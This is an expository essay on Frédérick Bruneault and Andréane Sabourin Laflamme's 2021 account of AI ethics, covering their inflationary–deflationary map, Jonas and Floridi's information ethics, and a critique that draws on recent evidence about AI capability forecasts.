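# Frédérick Bruneault on the social ubiquity of information technologies and the ethics of AI

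## The authors and the debate they entered, up to 2021

Frédérick Bruneault and Andréane Sabourin Laflamme are philosophers from Quebec who write together on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). They published their main argument, *Éthique de l’intelligence artificielle et ubiquité sociale des technologies de l’information*, in May 2021 in *tic&société*, a French-language journal about information and communication technologies (ICT), which range from writing to computer networks and AI. Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme (2021) argued that AI ethics has to start from the presence of these technologies in nearly every part of social life, which has left society unable to function without them. They called this the ubiquity of ICT. They thought much of the field leaned towards starting from either the prospect of a superhuman machine or the idea that AI is a neutral tool. They proposed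 to build instead on the information ethics of the Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi.

Both authors taught philosophy at the Cégep André-Laurendeau in Montreal. A cégep is a type of public college unique to Quebec, where students spend two years between secondary school and university, or three years learning a technical occupation. Bruneault was also an associate professor at the École des médias, the media school of the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM), where he took part in GRISQ, a research group on information and everyday surveillance. Sabourin Laflamme listed technology and law as her interests. Her affiliations changed soon afterwards. *Former à l’éthique de l’IA en enseignement supérieur* (Bruneault, Sabourin Laflamme and Mondoux, 2022) lists her at both the college and UQAM, and *Repenser la question sociale en éthique de l’IA* (Sabourin Laflamme, 2023) lists her at the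 Université de Sherbrooke.

### Guidelines and their critics

Around 2020, much of the work in AI ethics consisted of writing principles. One set, the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI, came out of the Université de Montréal in 2018. The organisation behind it, Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable (2018), addressed the text to any person, civil-society group or company that wanted to help develop AI responsibly, and added recommendations on algorithmic governance, digital literacy, the inclusion of diversity and ecological sustainability.

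Other groups had already published similar documents when the Montreal Declaration was drafted. In a companion survey, Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable (2018) compared seven of them: one from Google, three from non-governmental bodies (the engineers' association IEEE, the AI Now Institute and the group behind the Asilomar principles) and three that it classed as national policy, two French and one British. A year later Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena counted 84 sets of guidelines, a figure that Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme cite. According to Université Laval's *La moralité de l'intelligence artificielle*, a summary of a 2019 paper by Sasha Luccioni and Yoshua Bengio, most research on the social and ethical impact of AI had so far focused on defining principles and guidelines. Ouellet (2021), in *Logique algorithmique et reproduction sociétale*, wrote of a veritable industry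 of AI ethics and gave the Montreal Declaration as his example.

By then, criticism of AI ethics guidelines was also familiar. The Ethics Blog (2020) reported the view of Michele Farisco, Kathinka Evers and Arleen Salles that ethics is a continuing process of reflection before it is a set of guidelines. Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme took up a sharper criticism from Thilo Hagendorff and Brent Mittelstadt, that guidelines usually list general principles without ranking them or examining them much, and that practitioners can hardly apply these lists as they stand. For example, if a hospital wants to train a diagnostic program on its patients' records, a list that includes both well-being and privacy identifies what is at stake but doesn't help the hospital decide between them.

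Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme wrote that the lists were praiseworthy given how fast AI was developing, and better than the absence of ethical thought that still prevailed in many technical and business settings. But they argued that the writers of guidelines only touched on the basic questions and never went back to the theories behind their own positions. That explains some of the guidelines' failure, though perhaps not the largest part. Better theory can help when a principle changes nothing because its writers were confused about it, but not when no one has the power to make a company follow it.

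### What the disputants meant by ethics, and by AI

The confusion begins with the word "ethics", which covers four levels of question that writers on AI mostly fail to separate. Professional ethics concerns the duties of an occupation. For a program that ranks job applicants, these include what the engineers owe the employer and the applicants, such as honest testing. Applied ethics concerns whether employers should screen people this way at all, and under what conditions. Normative ethics is more general and concerns what makes any action right or wrong. At the most abstract level, meta-ethics concerns what moral judgements are and whether anything could justify them. A code of conduct that opens with human dignity and closes with rules on documentation crosses several of these levels, usually without its drafters noticing. The field has been slow to settle such matters. Ratti (2025), in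 *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, still placed AI ethics at the very beginning of its standardisation as a discipline.

At the normative level, philosophers usually distinguish three classical theories. Deontology judges an action by whether it respects duties, such as the duty not to use people merely as means. Consequentialism judges it by its results. Virtue ethics asks what a person of good character would do. If the ranking program found better candidates by using data that the applicants never agreed to share, a consequentialist could weigh the gain against the intrusion. A deontologist who regards obtaining consent as a duty could not accept the intrusion, however large the gain. A virtue ethicist might worry most about how relying on a machine would affect the employer's own judgement.

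Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme found that writers on AI either took one of these theories for granted or mixed several that may contradict each other. Mixing has a fair defence, since people who disagree about theory often agree about cases, and a public declaration needs all their signatures. But this defence fails when two principles conflict, and those are the cases for which people consult a guideline.

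People in the debate also had different kinds of AI in mind. An essay published in Revista IDEES in February 2020 warned that people would misunderstand each other unless they said which definition and which type of AI they meant. In 2019, the Quebec philosopher Jocelyn Maclure had distinguished two views of what AI ethics should focus on. On what he called the inflationary view, it should concentrate on long-term consequences, above all the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. On the deflationary view, which Maclure holds, it should deal with the systems that companies and governments actually use. Maclure and M.-N. Saint-Pierre had written in 2018 that machine domination of the world was too improbable to be central to ethical and legal thinking.

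Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme adopted the distinction but treated its two terms as relative. Someone who expects automation to eliminate whole professions looks inflationary compared with a privacy lawyer and deflationary compared with someone who fears human extinction. They also shared Maclure's technical premise that AGI was nowhere in sight. They made this forecast before the large language models of the following years, so this part of the case for deflation rests on facts that have been changing since.

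The two authors saw an older debate about technology in general behind the one about machines. Technological determinism is the thesis that technology develops inevitably and irreversibly, whatever people decide. If it is true, people can only foresee what is coming and prepare. Technological neutrality is the thesis that devices have no moral character of their own. On this view, good and bad come only from the user, and the remedy for harm is to regulate use. The two authors put determinism at the far end of the inflationary side, as the "substantialist" position, and neutrality at the far end of the deflationary side, as the "instrumentalist" one.

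One can reject both neutrality and determinism, and few people hold either view in pure form. The engineers of a video platform, for example, choose what its recommendation program will maximise, such as viewing time. Their choice shapes what millions of people watch, whatever those people intend, which counts against neutrality. The example also counts against determinism, because the engineers could have chosen something else.

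### Bruneault's starting point in Hans Jonas

Bruneault had worked on technology for years before he wrote about AI, through the work of the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993). He wrote his doctoral thesis on Jonas, *Fondement d'une éthique pour la civilisation technologique* (Bruneault, 2010), jointly for the University of Ottawa and the Université Paris-Sorbonne. In it he argued that a single theme, the critique of dualism, unites Jonas's scattered writings on ancient Gnosticism, biology and responsibility.

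Jonas had presented his case for a new ethics at a congress in Los Angeles in September 1972. In that address, *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) identified what all earlier ethics had silently assumed. Moralists had taken the human condition as fixed and thought they could determine the human good from it. They had also assumed that actions affect only people nearby and in the near future. That last assumption no longer held, because modern technology had created a realm of collective action in which, as Jonas put it, "doer, deed, and effect are no longer the same" as they were between neighbours. His first example was the vulnerability of nature, which nobody had suspected until the damage began to show.

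In *The Concept of Responsibility*, an extract from the book he was then writing, Jonas condensed the argument into a syllogism. Technological power has decisively changed the nature and scope of human action. An ethics must match the types and powers of action it is meant to govern. Therefore ethics needs revision. Hardly anyone would dispute the first premise. The second is easier to dispute, since a consequentialist can reply that if actions now reach further, there are more consequences to count, but the rule for counting them stays the same. To rebut this, Jonas has to show that the old theories lack something that applying them more widely could not supply.

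In *Comment définir une éthique pour notre civilisation technologique*, an article for the journal *Laval théologique et philosophique*, Bruneault (2012) tried to say what was missing. He begins from a paradox. People can now destroy humanity, by nuclear war for instance, and so need a firm ethics more than ever, yet many philosophers doubt more than ever that ethics can have a rational foundation. He traces both developments to modern science, which treats the world as a collection of objects. This approach gave people their technology, but it leaves no obvious place for values among the facts.

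His solution combines Jonas with another German philosopher, Karl-Otto Apel. Apel accepts the gap between what is and what ought to be, but argues that anyone who claims objective knowledge already relies on moral norms. He took the idea from Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of American pragmatism. Peirce held that a sign has meaning only in relation to an interpreter, and that knowledge is what inquiry would reach if it could go on indefinitely. Apel concludes that anyone who argues seriously appeals to an unlimited community of possible discussion partners and must hear them as equals.

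Bruneault found this convincing but thought that Apel drew too little from it. If everyone must be in a position to take part in moral argument, then everyone has a claim to the education and health that taking part requires. He also saw that Apel's principle covers how people should treat one another if there are people, but gives no reason why there should be any in the future. He thought Apel had no solid objection to a generation that judged it best for present discussion to use up the planet's resources.

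Bruneault looked for the missing reason in Jonas's philosophy of biology. A living thing keeps its form while constantly exchanging its matter, and it dies if it stops. So once there is life, some things are good or bad *for* a being. Humans can notice this, and Bruneault holds that they can also see that a world with such beings is better than one without them. This last step is the doubtful one, because food being good for a bacterium does not establish that the bacterium's existence is good. Bruneault's answer is that people simply perceive that it is. He grants that Jonas's purely logical objection to the gap between "is" and "ought" does not close it, so his argument depends heavily on this perception.

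Two asides in the 2012 article point towards the later work on AI, which in 2021 made the idea of an individual detached from social conditions one of its main targets. In a footnote, Bruneault complains that philosophers wrongly use the idea of a self-contained consciousness to put the individual, and individual rights, above every other moral consideration. He also calls the social theory behind Jonas's ethics largely deficient, although he admires Jonas.

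Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme mention Jonas only briefly in the 2021 article, to support the claim that ethical theory needs rethinking. They recall his view that technology has transformed human action and given it unprecedented reach, and add that the exponential growth of the digital world confirms it, but they don't argue the point further. Jonas had in mind damage to nature and to the conditions of human life, so they would need an argument to show that a credit-scoring program or a news feed changes human action in the same sense.

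### Two articles in one year

The French article has a close English counterpart, Bruneault and Laflamme's "AI Ethics" (2021), which PhilArchive had listed as forthcoming before *AI & Society* printed it in September 2021. The abstracts match almost sentence for sentence. In both, Bruneault and Laflamme complain that ethical reflection on AI stays within narrow areas of application, and they promise to clarify the main approaches and their philosophical assumptions in order to find the most promising one. The English abstract identifies that approach as Floridi's information ethics and announces areas for further work, while the French abstract does not mention Floridi. The question in the French title is how to think about AI "dans nos sociétés de l'information" (in our information societies), while in the English title it is how information ethics can help avoid conceptual pitfalls. The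 bibliographies overlap almost entirely, but only the French one includes Hagendorff's critique of guidelines, and only the English one includes Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio's work on public anxiety about AI. Because the two articles present the same argument in different framings, they should count as one source of support for it.

The French framing suited the issue of *tic&société* in which it appeared. Maxime Ouellet had put the issue together around algorithms and "societal reproduction", the ways a society keeps itself going over time. Ouellet argues that modern societies sustain themselves through language, culture and political institutions, and that algorithmic governance bypasses these by automating the production of knowledge. Other contributors wrote about software that extracts arguments from political debates, advice manuals for users of the dating application Tinder,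 and systems that recommend media content.

In the same issue, Baptiste Rappin drew on Heidegger to argue that the concept of information reduces language to data and so prepared the way for management by calculation. His argument conflicts with that of the Montreal philosophers Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme, who wanted to make information the central concept of ethics. Ouellet did not mention this conflict when he introduced the issue. He presented Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme as critics of two views that both ignore power, and he called these views substantialist and deflationary. The two philosophers, however, contrast substantialism with instrumentalism, and they describe the position they want as "reasonably deflationary".

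## The 2021 map of AI ethics and its critique of narrow approaches

Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme organize the field by treating every position in AI ethics (P) as a sum, P = E + T. E is the part that comes from ethical theory, such as deontology or consequentialism. T is the part that comes from the philosophy of technology, a view of what technology is and how far people control it. Someone who keeps the same E but changes T arrives at a different position, P′ = E + T′. The two authors hold that T matters far more than E in determining where a person stands between the inflationary and deflationary ends of the debate. Writers who start from different moral theories often end up at the same point between those ends, so the map omits the usual labels of ethical theory.

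They give no worked example, but suppose two writers are both consequentialists and want the AI policy with the best results for everyone affected. One believes that technology advances by its own momentum and that superhuman machines will follow. Those machines would have the largest consequences, so this writer wants money spent on making them safe and thinks a biased credit score hardly matters by comparison. The other believes that technology is a set of tools whose effects depend on the user, and so wants audits and penalties for misuse. The two share a standard of right and wrong but recommend almost entirely different policies. A deontologist who shared the second writer's view of technology would make nearly the same recommendations as that writer, for different reasons.

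The map also includes a real pair of thinkers who loosely fit the formula. Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the risk of runaway machine intelligence to a wide public, is towards the inflationary end, and Jocelyn Maclure is towards the deflationary end. Bostrom wants a future machine to act in line with human values, and Maclure wants present systems to respect people's rights. On the two authors' reading, neither thinks that AI calls for a new moral theory. They therefore share E, but in a weaker sense, because E here means a willingness to rely on existing theories rather than the one particular theory it stood for in the formula.

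T also sorts agendas better than verdicts. The consequentialist and the deontologist could agree on everything about technology and still disagree about using job applicants' data without consent.

### Panic or deliverance

The inflationary end starts from the idea of a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as an average person, a definition the two authors take from Bostrom. Such a machine would have more memory than a brain and work faster, so it would learn faster than any human could. Researchers had made overconfident predictions of this kind before the "AI winter" of the 1980s, when the field lost much of its support, and the two authors suspect that this history explains why some later researchers are careful about dates. But as they describe the inflationary camp, its members are sure that the machine will come and unsure only about when, how fast and by what technical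 route.

Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme trace this outlook to transhumanism, a movement that expects science and technology to radically alter the conditions of human existence. Transhumanists hope to replace organs with better artificial ones, and some seriously consider moving the mind from the brain to other hardware. Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme quote the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's description of the body as a "bloody mess of organic matter", which reminds them of a virulent form of Cartesian idealism that takes the separation of mind from body to an extreme. In earlier work, Bruneault had made the critique of dualism the key to reading Hans Jonas.

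At its extreme, this outlook becomes the substantialist position. On this view, people can't stop the machine from coming, so their most urgent task is to solve the "control problem" of making a machine far more intelligent than its makers act in line with human interests. The machine might cure diseases and end poverty, or it might destroy humanity, so people argue about whether to fear it or long for it. The two authors call this framing "panique ou délivrance" (panic or deliverance) and think its sensational side helps explain the media attention it received.

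The link to transhumanism is looser than they suggest. They admit that some inflationary writers hope for AGI while others dread it, and a person who fears that machines will end human life need not want to leave the body behind. The two groups share the belief that technology could transform human life, but many people who reject transhumanism believe that too.

### Maleficence or beneficence

The two authors' deflationary side includes Maclure, the position of Sasha Luccioni and Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal Declaration and most other guidelines. They also place the Moral Machine on this side. This online platform from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected 40 million decisions, from people in 233 countries and territories, about how a self-driving car should behave when it can't avoid a collision.

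This side rests on classical liberalism, which defends individual rights and basic freedoms. On this view, AI should be brought under existing rules, so it must not discriminate and must respect privacy and individual freedom. Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme call these aims imperative, but they object to the instrumentalist extreme, which turns the liberal individual into a disembodied user. This user picks tools to reach chosen ends, fully controls both the tools and their own thoughts, and has an identity that social and material conditions, including technology, do not shape. If people are like this, AI can only be as good or bad as its users' purposes. They call this framing "malfaisance ou bienfaisance" (maleficence or beneficence).

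One result is that too much depends on consent. If users are in full control, a company that has obtained their agreement has done its part, and users must protect themselves. Suppose a delivery company asks its couriers to accept constant location tracking. They all agree, the company stores the data safely, and its program treats no group worse than another, so nobody has broken a rule on privacy or discrimination. But the company now knows which couriers will accept a low fee on a rainy day, while the couriers don't know how it sets the fee. This gives the company more bargaining power over all of them, which checking each courier's consent would not reveal.

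Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme see this gap in what they call the applied ethics of AI. Its practitioners look for legal problems raised by new technical capacities, such as who is liable for an accident with a self-driving car or what counts as a breach of confidentiality, and then propose adjustments. They fit AI into a framework of rights without questioning or modifying that framework, and they don't evaluate the new power relations that the use of AI creates. Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme still consider applied ethics an indispensable part of AI ethics, and object only to treating it as the whole field.

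Similarly, they write that the technical side of AI must be at the heart of any satisfactory ethics, but that it can't be a sufficient basis for one or replace the philosophical work of placing a position within the history of ethics. An engineer can establish that a fraud-detection program wrongly flags one group twice as often as another, but can't determine by further measurement whether the two rates ought to be equal, or how much accuracy it would be right to give up to equalize them.

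A liberal can reasonably reply to the charge about power that liberal states have long had labour law and collective bargaining, which exist because individual consent protects workers poorly. Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault later conceded something close to this in *Including a Social Perspective In AI Ethics* (2023), where they count the liberal philosopher John Rawls among those who put moral questions back into their social and political setting. The criticism therefore applies to a narrow, individualist liberalism, but less clearly to Maclure, whose 2018 survey with M.-N. Saint-Pierre covered changes in working relations.

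### Ethics as usual

Instrumentalists say that substantialists let improbable scenarios distract them. Substantialists reply that instrumentalists underestimate the disruption AI causes and ignore how it may change people's understanding of themselves and their relations with others. Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme think both have a point, and that the camps therefore reinforce each other, since each can justify its own approach by pointing to the other's weakness without repairing its own. The debate gets stuck, though many recent writers have avoided this by taking a middle position.

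Like both extremes, however, most people in the middle assume that AI requires no fundamental change to the classical moral theories, so one can pick a theory and apply it. The two authors call this assumption "ethics as usual", after "business as usual". Inflationary and deflationary writers disagree about which problems AI raises but agree that the existing theories can deal with them.

The 2021 article contains little argument that this is a mistake. The two authors say that the limits of the classical theories are well known, that the debates about them are too long to repeat, and that borrowing from several theories to fill the gaps in one makes matters worse. For readers who don't already agree, they only cite a survey.

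In 2023 they gave a more concrete reason. The classical theories focus on an individual who acts, so people who apply them to AI tend to look for such an individual in the machine and ask whether engineers should program a deontological, a consequentialist or a virtuous robot. That question makes some sense for a self-driving car or a chatbot, but little for facial recognition or a program that picks what people see online, and most of the AI that people deal with is of the latter sort. This is a good criticism of how people use the theories, but it is less damaging to the theories themselves, because a consequentialist can leave the program's "choices" aside and assess the company's decision to deploy it.

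From all this, Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme derive three conditions for a satisfactory AI ethics:

1. It avoids both the substantialist and the instrumentalist position by being "reasonably deflationary".
2. It places the ethical questions within the social and political setting that the ubiquity of ICT has produced.
3. It rethinks and updates the classical moral theories, and explains coherently what its own theoretical basis is.

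They find that several recent positions meet the first condition and a good number of those meet the second, but few authors even attempt the third. The third condition, the demand for new theory, therefore narrows the field most, although it rests on the thinnest argument in the article. They choose Floridi's information ethics because they think it meets all three. The social and political condition relies on what they call the critical political perspective, which studies AI through power relations and algorithmic governance. They say this work deserved a full section, but they had no space for one.

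### Is anyone a determinist?

To illustrate determinism, the two authors quote Bostrom's claim that if people don't stop their efforts at scientific and technological development, everything that such development can achieve will eventually be achieved. But Bostrom's "if" makes the result depend on whether people keep trying, whereas a determinist believes technology takes its course whatever people decide. The sentence also leaves open the order in which technologies arrive, and in the same book Bostrom recommends slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Stuart Russell, whom the two authors cite alongside Bostrom on existential risk, proposes in *Human Compatible* (2019) to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and so let people correct them. Both proposals assume that people can influence how technology develops.

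Part of their reading is still defensible. One can be fatalistic about whether AGI will come without being fatalistic about what it will do, and Bostrom may well think that nobody will get the whole world to stop trying. The two authors also have a general defence, which is that the extremes are "positions types", standard positions that mark the ends of a scale and that few people hold without qualification. They describe these positions to detect their influence on more moderate views. This justifies the map, but it doesn't make Bostrom's sentence determinist. In 2023 Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault again tied the substantialist end to named people. They associated it with Bostrom, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the physicist Max Tegmark, on the ground that all three consider the arrival of AGI inevitable.

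The 2023 paper also added a history to the map, now placing worry about AGI in a "first wave" of AI ethics that lasted from the 2000s to the mid-2010s. The symbol of this wave was a 2015 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, whose signatories included Bostrom, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Deflationary concerns such as bias and surveillance then overshadowed the worry about AGI, which returned in 2023 with GPT-4 and similar models. That year, the same institute published a second letter urging a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

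That second letter fits the map badly, since people who call for a pause must think a pause is possible. More recent warnings fit it badly for the same reason. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that in 2027 a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI, but only "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that AI able to improve itself may be less than a year away and would probably kill everyone, but still writes that "The labs could choose to stop."

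The map mistakenly puts two separate beliefs on one line, a forecast of what machines will be able to do and a view about whether people can change the course of technology. Mowshowitz combines an extreme forecast with a firm belief in choice. The French thinker Jacques Ellul did roughly the reverse. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, whose categories Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault compare with their own, classes Ellul as a substantialist, and Ellul's case did not depend on AGI. Bengio, whom the 2021 article lists on the deflationary side, signed the 2023 letter, and a conversion to determinism would be an odd explanation for his signature. The formula needs a third term, F for forecast, which, unlike the other two, can be checked fairly directly.

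### Is AGI still out of sight?

In the 2021 article, the two authors predicted that AGI, which did not yet exist, would not exist in the foreseeable future. They cited books from 1999 and 2015 and made a historical argument. Researchers had once tried to reproduce the human mind by writing rules for manipulating symbols, an approach later nicknamed "good old-fashioned AI". The field recovered from the AI winter after abandoning that ambition, and it now produced weak AI, which automates particular tasks.

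The conclusion doesn't follow, because symbolic rules were one method of reaching general intelligence, and researchers can drop a method and reach the goal by another. The definition that the two authors took from Bostrom requires a machine that does most jobs as well as an average person, not the reproduction of a mind. When the worry returned in 2023, they classified it as a revival of inflationary discourse and did not reconsider the forecast.

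There is now much better evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working hours, that a model completes on half its attempts. It was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure with much longer tasks. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks come largely from software and have checkable answers.

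The growth rate is more trustworthy than the exact number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The hours also don't measure difficulty evenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three minutes to thirty is much easier for AI than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

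It is less clear how far these results apply to other intellectual work. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did rate some newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

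Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated length was 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. This gap is a reason for caution about using METR's curve to predict when AGI will arrive.

It offers less support for the 2021 premise, because it concerns how long a task AI can handle in a working research lab, and AI that can do such work is already far from weak AI built for one purpose. AI is also speeding up its own development. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic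 redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

Tests of judgement show that no model yet does most intellectual work as well as people do. But it is no longer true that AGI is nowhere in sight. Informed people now disagree about whether it is a few years away or much further, so an AI ethics can't rest on the assumption that it is far off.

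This damages only half of the first of the three conditions. The rejection of determinism and neutrality still holds, because people choose what to build and their choices shape how others live. But the instruction to be "reasonably deflationary" depended on AGI being remote. Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme could replace that phrase with a call for attention to follow the evidence about systems in use and those likely to come soon. The control problem would then be one question among others, and they could no longer set it aside as speculation.

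The other two conditions don't depend on the premise. Society relies on ICT whether or not a machine can do most jobs, and if a few companies owned such a machine, questions about power would become more pressing. The couriers would still not know how the company sets their fee, and would be easier to replace. The demand to revise moral theory rests on the claim that classical theories focus too much on the individual agent and too little on social conditions. That claim may be wrong, but progress towards AGI is not evidence against it.

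## Ubiquity and information ethics, the 2021 proposal

For most of history, people used ICT to record events that would have happened anyway, such as a harvest entered in a ledger. Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme adopt Floridi's view that this has changed, at least in the post-industrial societies of the G7 countries, where social, economic and political life now depends on ICT. They call this dependence ubiquity. A bank that loses its computer records, for example, loses the accounts themselves, because most of the money exists only as entries in those records.

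Floridi calls the period that begins with this dependence "hyperhistory". In prehistory, as the two authors summarise him, societies repeated the same cycles of life. History began when people could store a collective memory, above all in writing, and build complex cultures on it. In hyperhistory, human welfare depends "mostly on the successful and efficient management of the life-cycle of information". Floridi calls the environment made up of all this information the "infosphere", by analogy with the biosphere. In his view, people have always lived in it, but only the spread of ICT has made this obvious.

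Floridi uses the word "onlife" for daily life in which online and offline are no longer separate. The two authors think the COVID-19 lockdowns sped up this change by moving much of work and friendship onto screens. They list four changes that Floridi associates with onlife. The distinction between the real and the virtual blurs, as does the distinction between people, nature and artefacts. Information, once scarce, is now overabundant, which French speakers call "infobésité". And people increasingly describe the world through processes and relations instead of separate things, as a bank does when it treats a customer mainly as a pattern of payments.

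People can depend on a technology and still choose its form, so describing technology as an engine that drives society need not imply the determinism that the authors reject. A city can't function without electricity, for example, but its council can decide where the power comes from. Russo (2018), in *Digital Technologies, Ethical Questions, and the Need of an Informational Framework*, recommends the informational approach as a way out of determinism, which Russo finds in both utopian and dystopian views of technology. Floridi (2013), in *The Ethics of Information*, holds people responsible for building the infosphere and for its well-being, which would make no sense if they had no influence on it.

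### Why new rules would not be enough

Floridi calls the information revolution the "fourth revolution", the latest in a series of blows to human self-importance. Copernicus removed the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin removed humans from their special place among living things, and Freud questioned whether people control their own thoughts. According to Floridi, the fourth revolution shows that information is central to human identity and that humans are no longer alone in producing it.

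The two authors conclude that moral theory itself needs rethinking. They don't spell out this step, but consent is a good test of it. Suppose a law requires a video platform to get users' agreement before it personalises what they see. A man who agreed at fifteen is now twenty-five, and ten years of recommendations have helped form his tastes, his friendships and his idea of what is normal. He still agrees, but his agreement is poor evidence that the platform has been good for him, because the platform helped produce that agreement. A clearer consent form wouldn't change this.

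The example is awkward for any theory that measures a person's good by whether they get what they want. It is less awkward for a consequentialist who measures health or knowledge instead, or for a deontologist who asks whether the man can still reflect on his choices. So ubiquity is a reason to revise some versions of the classical theories, but a weak reason to abandon them. The two authors don't propose abandoning these theories. They want to bring information ethics into discussion with them to help update them.

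### How information ethics works

Floridi describes his theory as "a non-standard (because patient-oriented), ontocentric and e-nvironmental macroethics". A macroethics is a general moral theory, rather than the ethics of one profession or technology.

A moral patient is whoever or whatever an action affects. According to Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme, virtue ethics evaluates the agent, and deontology and consequentialism evaluate the act, whereas information ethics starts from the patient and considers how the act affects the patient's chances of flourishing. The contrast with consequentialism is weaker than they suggest, since consequentialists also evaluate an act by its effects on others. Consequentialism and information ethics differ more over who or what counts morally.

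"Ontocentric" means that everything that exists counts, including non-living things. Floridi holds that everything is an informational entity. The philosopher Philip Brey (2008), in *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?*, explains that the notion comes from object-oriented programming, in which a programmer models a thing as data about its state and procedures for its behaviour. A table modelled this way has a height, a position, and a rule for what happens when someone pushes it. Each such entity has some value, but other considerations can override it. The two authors add that the value depends on how much informational organisation the entity embodies. They also leave room for a special, perhaps absolute, status for humans, as beings who create and understand meaning. Since they write that machines now produce meaning too, the special status has to rest on understanding,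 which they don't explain.

The hyphen in "e-nvironmental" marks a difference from earlier environmental ethics, which contrasted untouched nature with the artificial world. On Floridi's view, people act in surroundings that earlier generations largely made, and they make the surroundings in which later generations will have to act. Engineers who design a national payment system, for example, help determine what people will be able to do decades later. This approach includes future generations from the start, whereas Bruneault had complained in 2012 that Apel's ethics protected them poorly.

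The theory also includes a method, which is to analyze things at different levels of abstraction. A level of abstraction is a choice of which features of a thing to observe. In Brey's example, a table is a solid object at one level and a collection of atoms at another, and both descriptions are correct. The two authors use the method to evaluate AI separately for individuals, relations between people, groups, societies and generations. A program that does no noticeable harm to any one user may still harm a society.

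Floridi modelled his four principles on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. In them, he uses "entropy", a term from thermodynamics and later cybernetics, to mean the disorganisation or destruction of what makes up the infosphere.

0. People ought not to cause informational entropy.
1. They ought to prevent it.
2. They ought to eliminate it.
3. They ought to promote informational flourishing.

Rafael Capurro (2008), in *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology*, quotes the 1999 version of the last principle, which called for increasing the quantity, quality and variety of information. A platform that floods people with posts does well on quantity, although Floridi later listed overabundance among the changes that ethics has to deal with. The newer wording avoids this problem, but the principle now depends entirely on what flourishing is.

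### Personal data as part of the person

The two authors follow Floridi in rejecting the common view that the unwanted collection of personal data is theft. If humans are informational beings, their data describe what they fundamentally are, and are not something they own, like a bicycle. Using the data to a person's detriment is therefore closer to kidnapping than to stealing.

Suppose a pharmacy sells a woman's prescription records to an insurer, which then raises her premium. If the records were her property, the main questions would be whether she authorised the sale and how much they were worth. Theft fits the case poorly, because she still has the information. If the records are part of her, the wrong is what the insurer did to her with them, and paying her the market price wouldn't cancel it. Her signature on a form might not settle the matter either, since people can't validly sell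 themselves. This supports the criticism made earlier in the paper that instrumentalists put too much weight on consent.

The comparison still exaggerates, because the insurer doesn't take away anyone's freedom of movement as a kidnapper does. The comparison also applies unevenly, because a diary reveals more of a person than a shoe size does, and a genetic test reveals facts about a brother who never took it. In 2013, Floridi discusses this problem as one of the objections to his theory, namely that it doesn't specify which information constitutes an individual.

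### A recommendation system as an illustration

Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme want people to evaluate each AI system by whether it promotes flourishing or creates entropy, but they don't work through an example. One possible example, not theirs, is a video platform's program that recommends whatever keeps people watching.

For individuals, a girl who takes up running finds good training advice, but is then shown a stream of videos on extreme dieting that make her ill. For groups, speakers of a small language find one another and start making films, while members of another minority attract harassment whenever they post. For society, more people can publish than ever before, but voters in the same election see few of the same facts.

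The principles give the engineers a reason to reduce the dieting videos and the harassment, problems they would not have found by checking only for consent and discrimination. This guidance is useful when a remedy requires little sacrifice.

But suppose the engineers can show everyone more election news only by showing fewer films in the small language, so that the society gains at the group's expense. The principle of flourishing favours both sides, and the principle against causing entropy counts against harming either. Even if the numbering of the principles set a strict order of priority, as in Asimov's laws, it would rank only kinds of duty, and the same duties apply to both sides here. The engineers can use the levels of abstraction to see where the effects fall, but not to decide which effects matter more.

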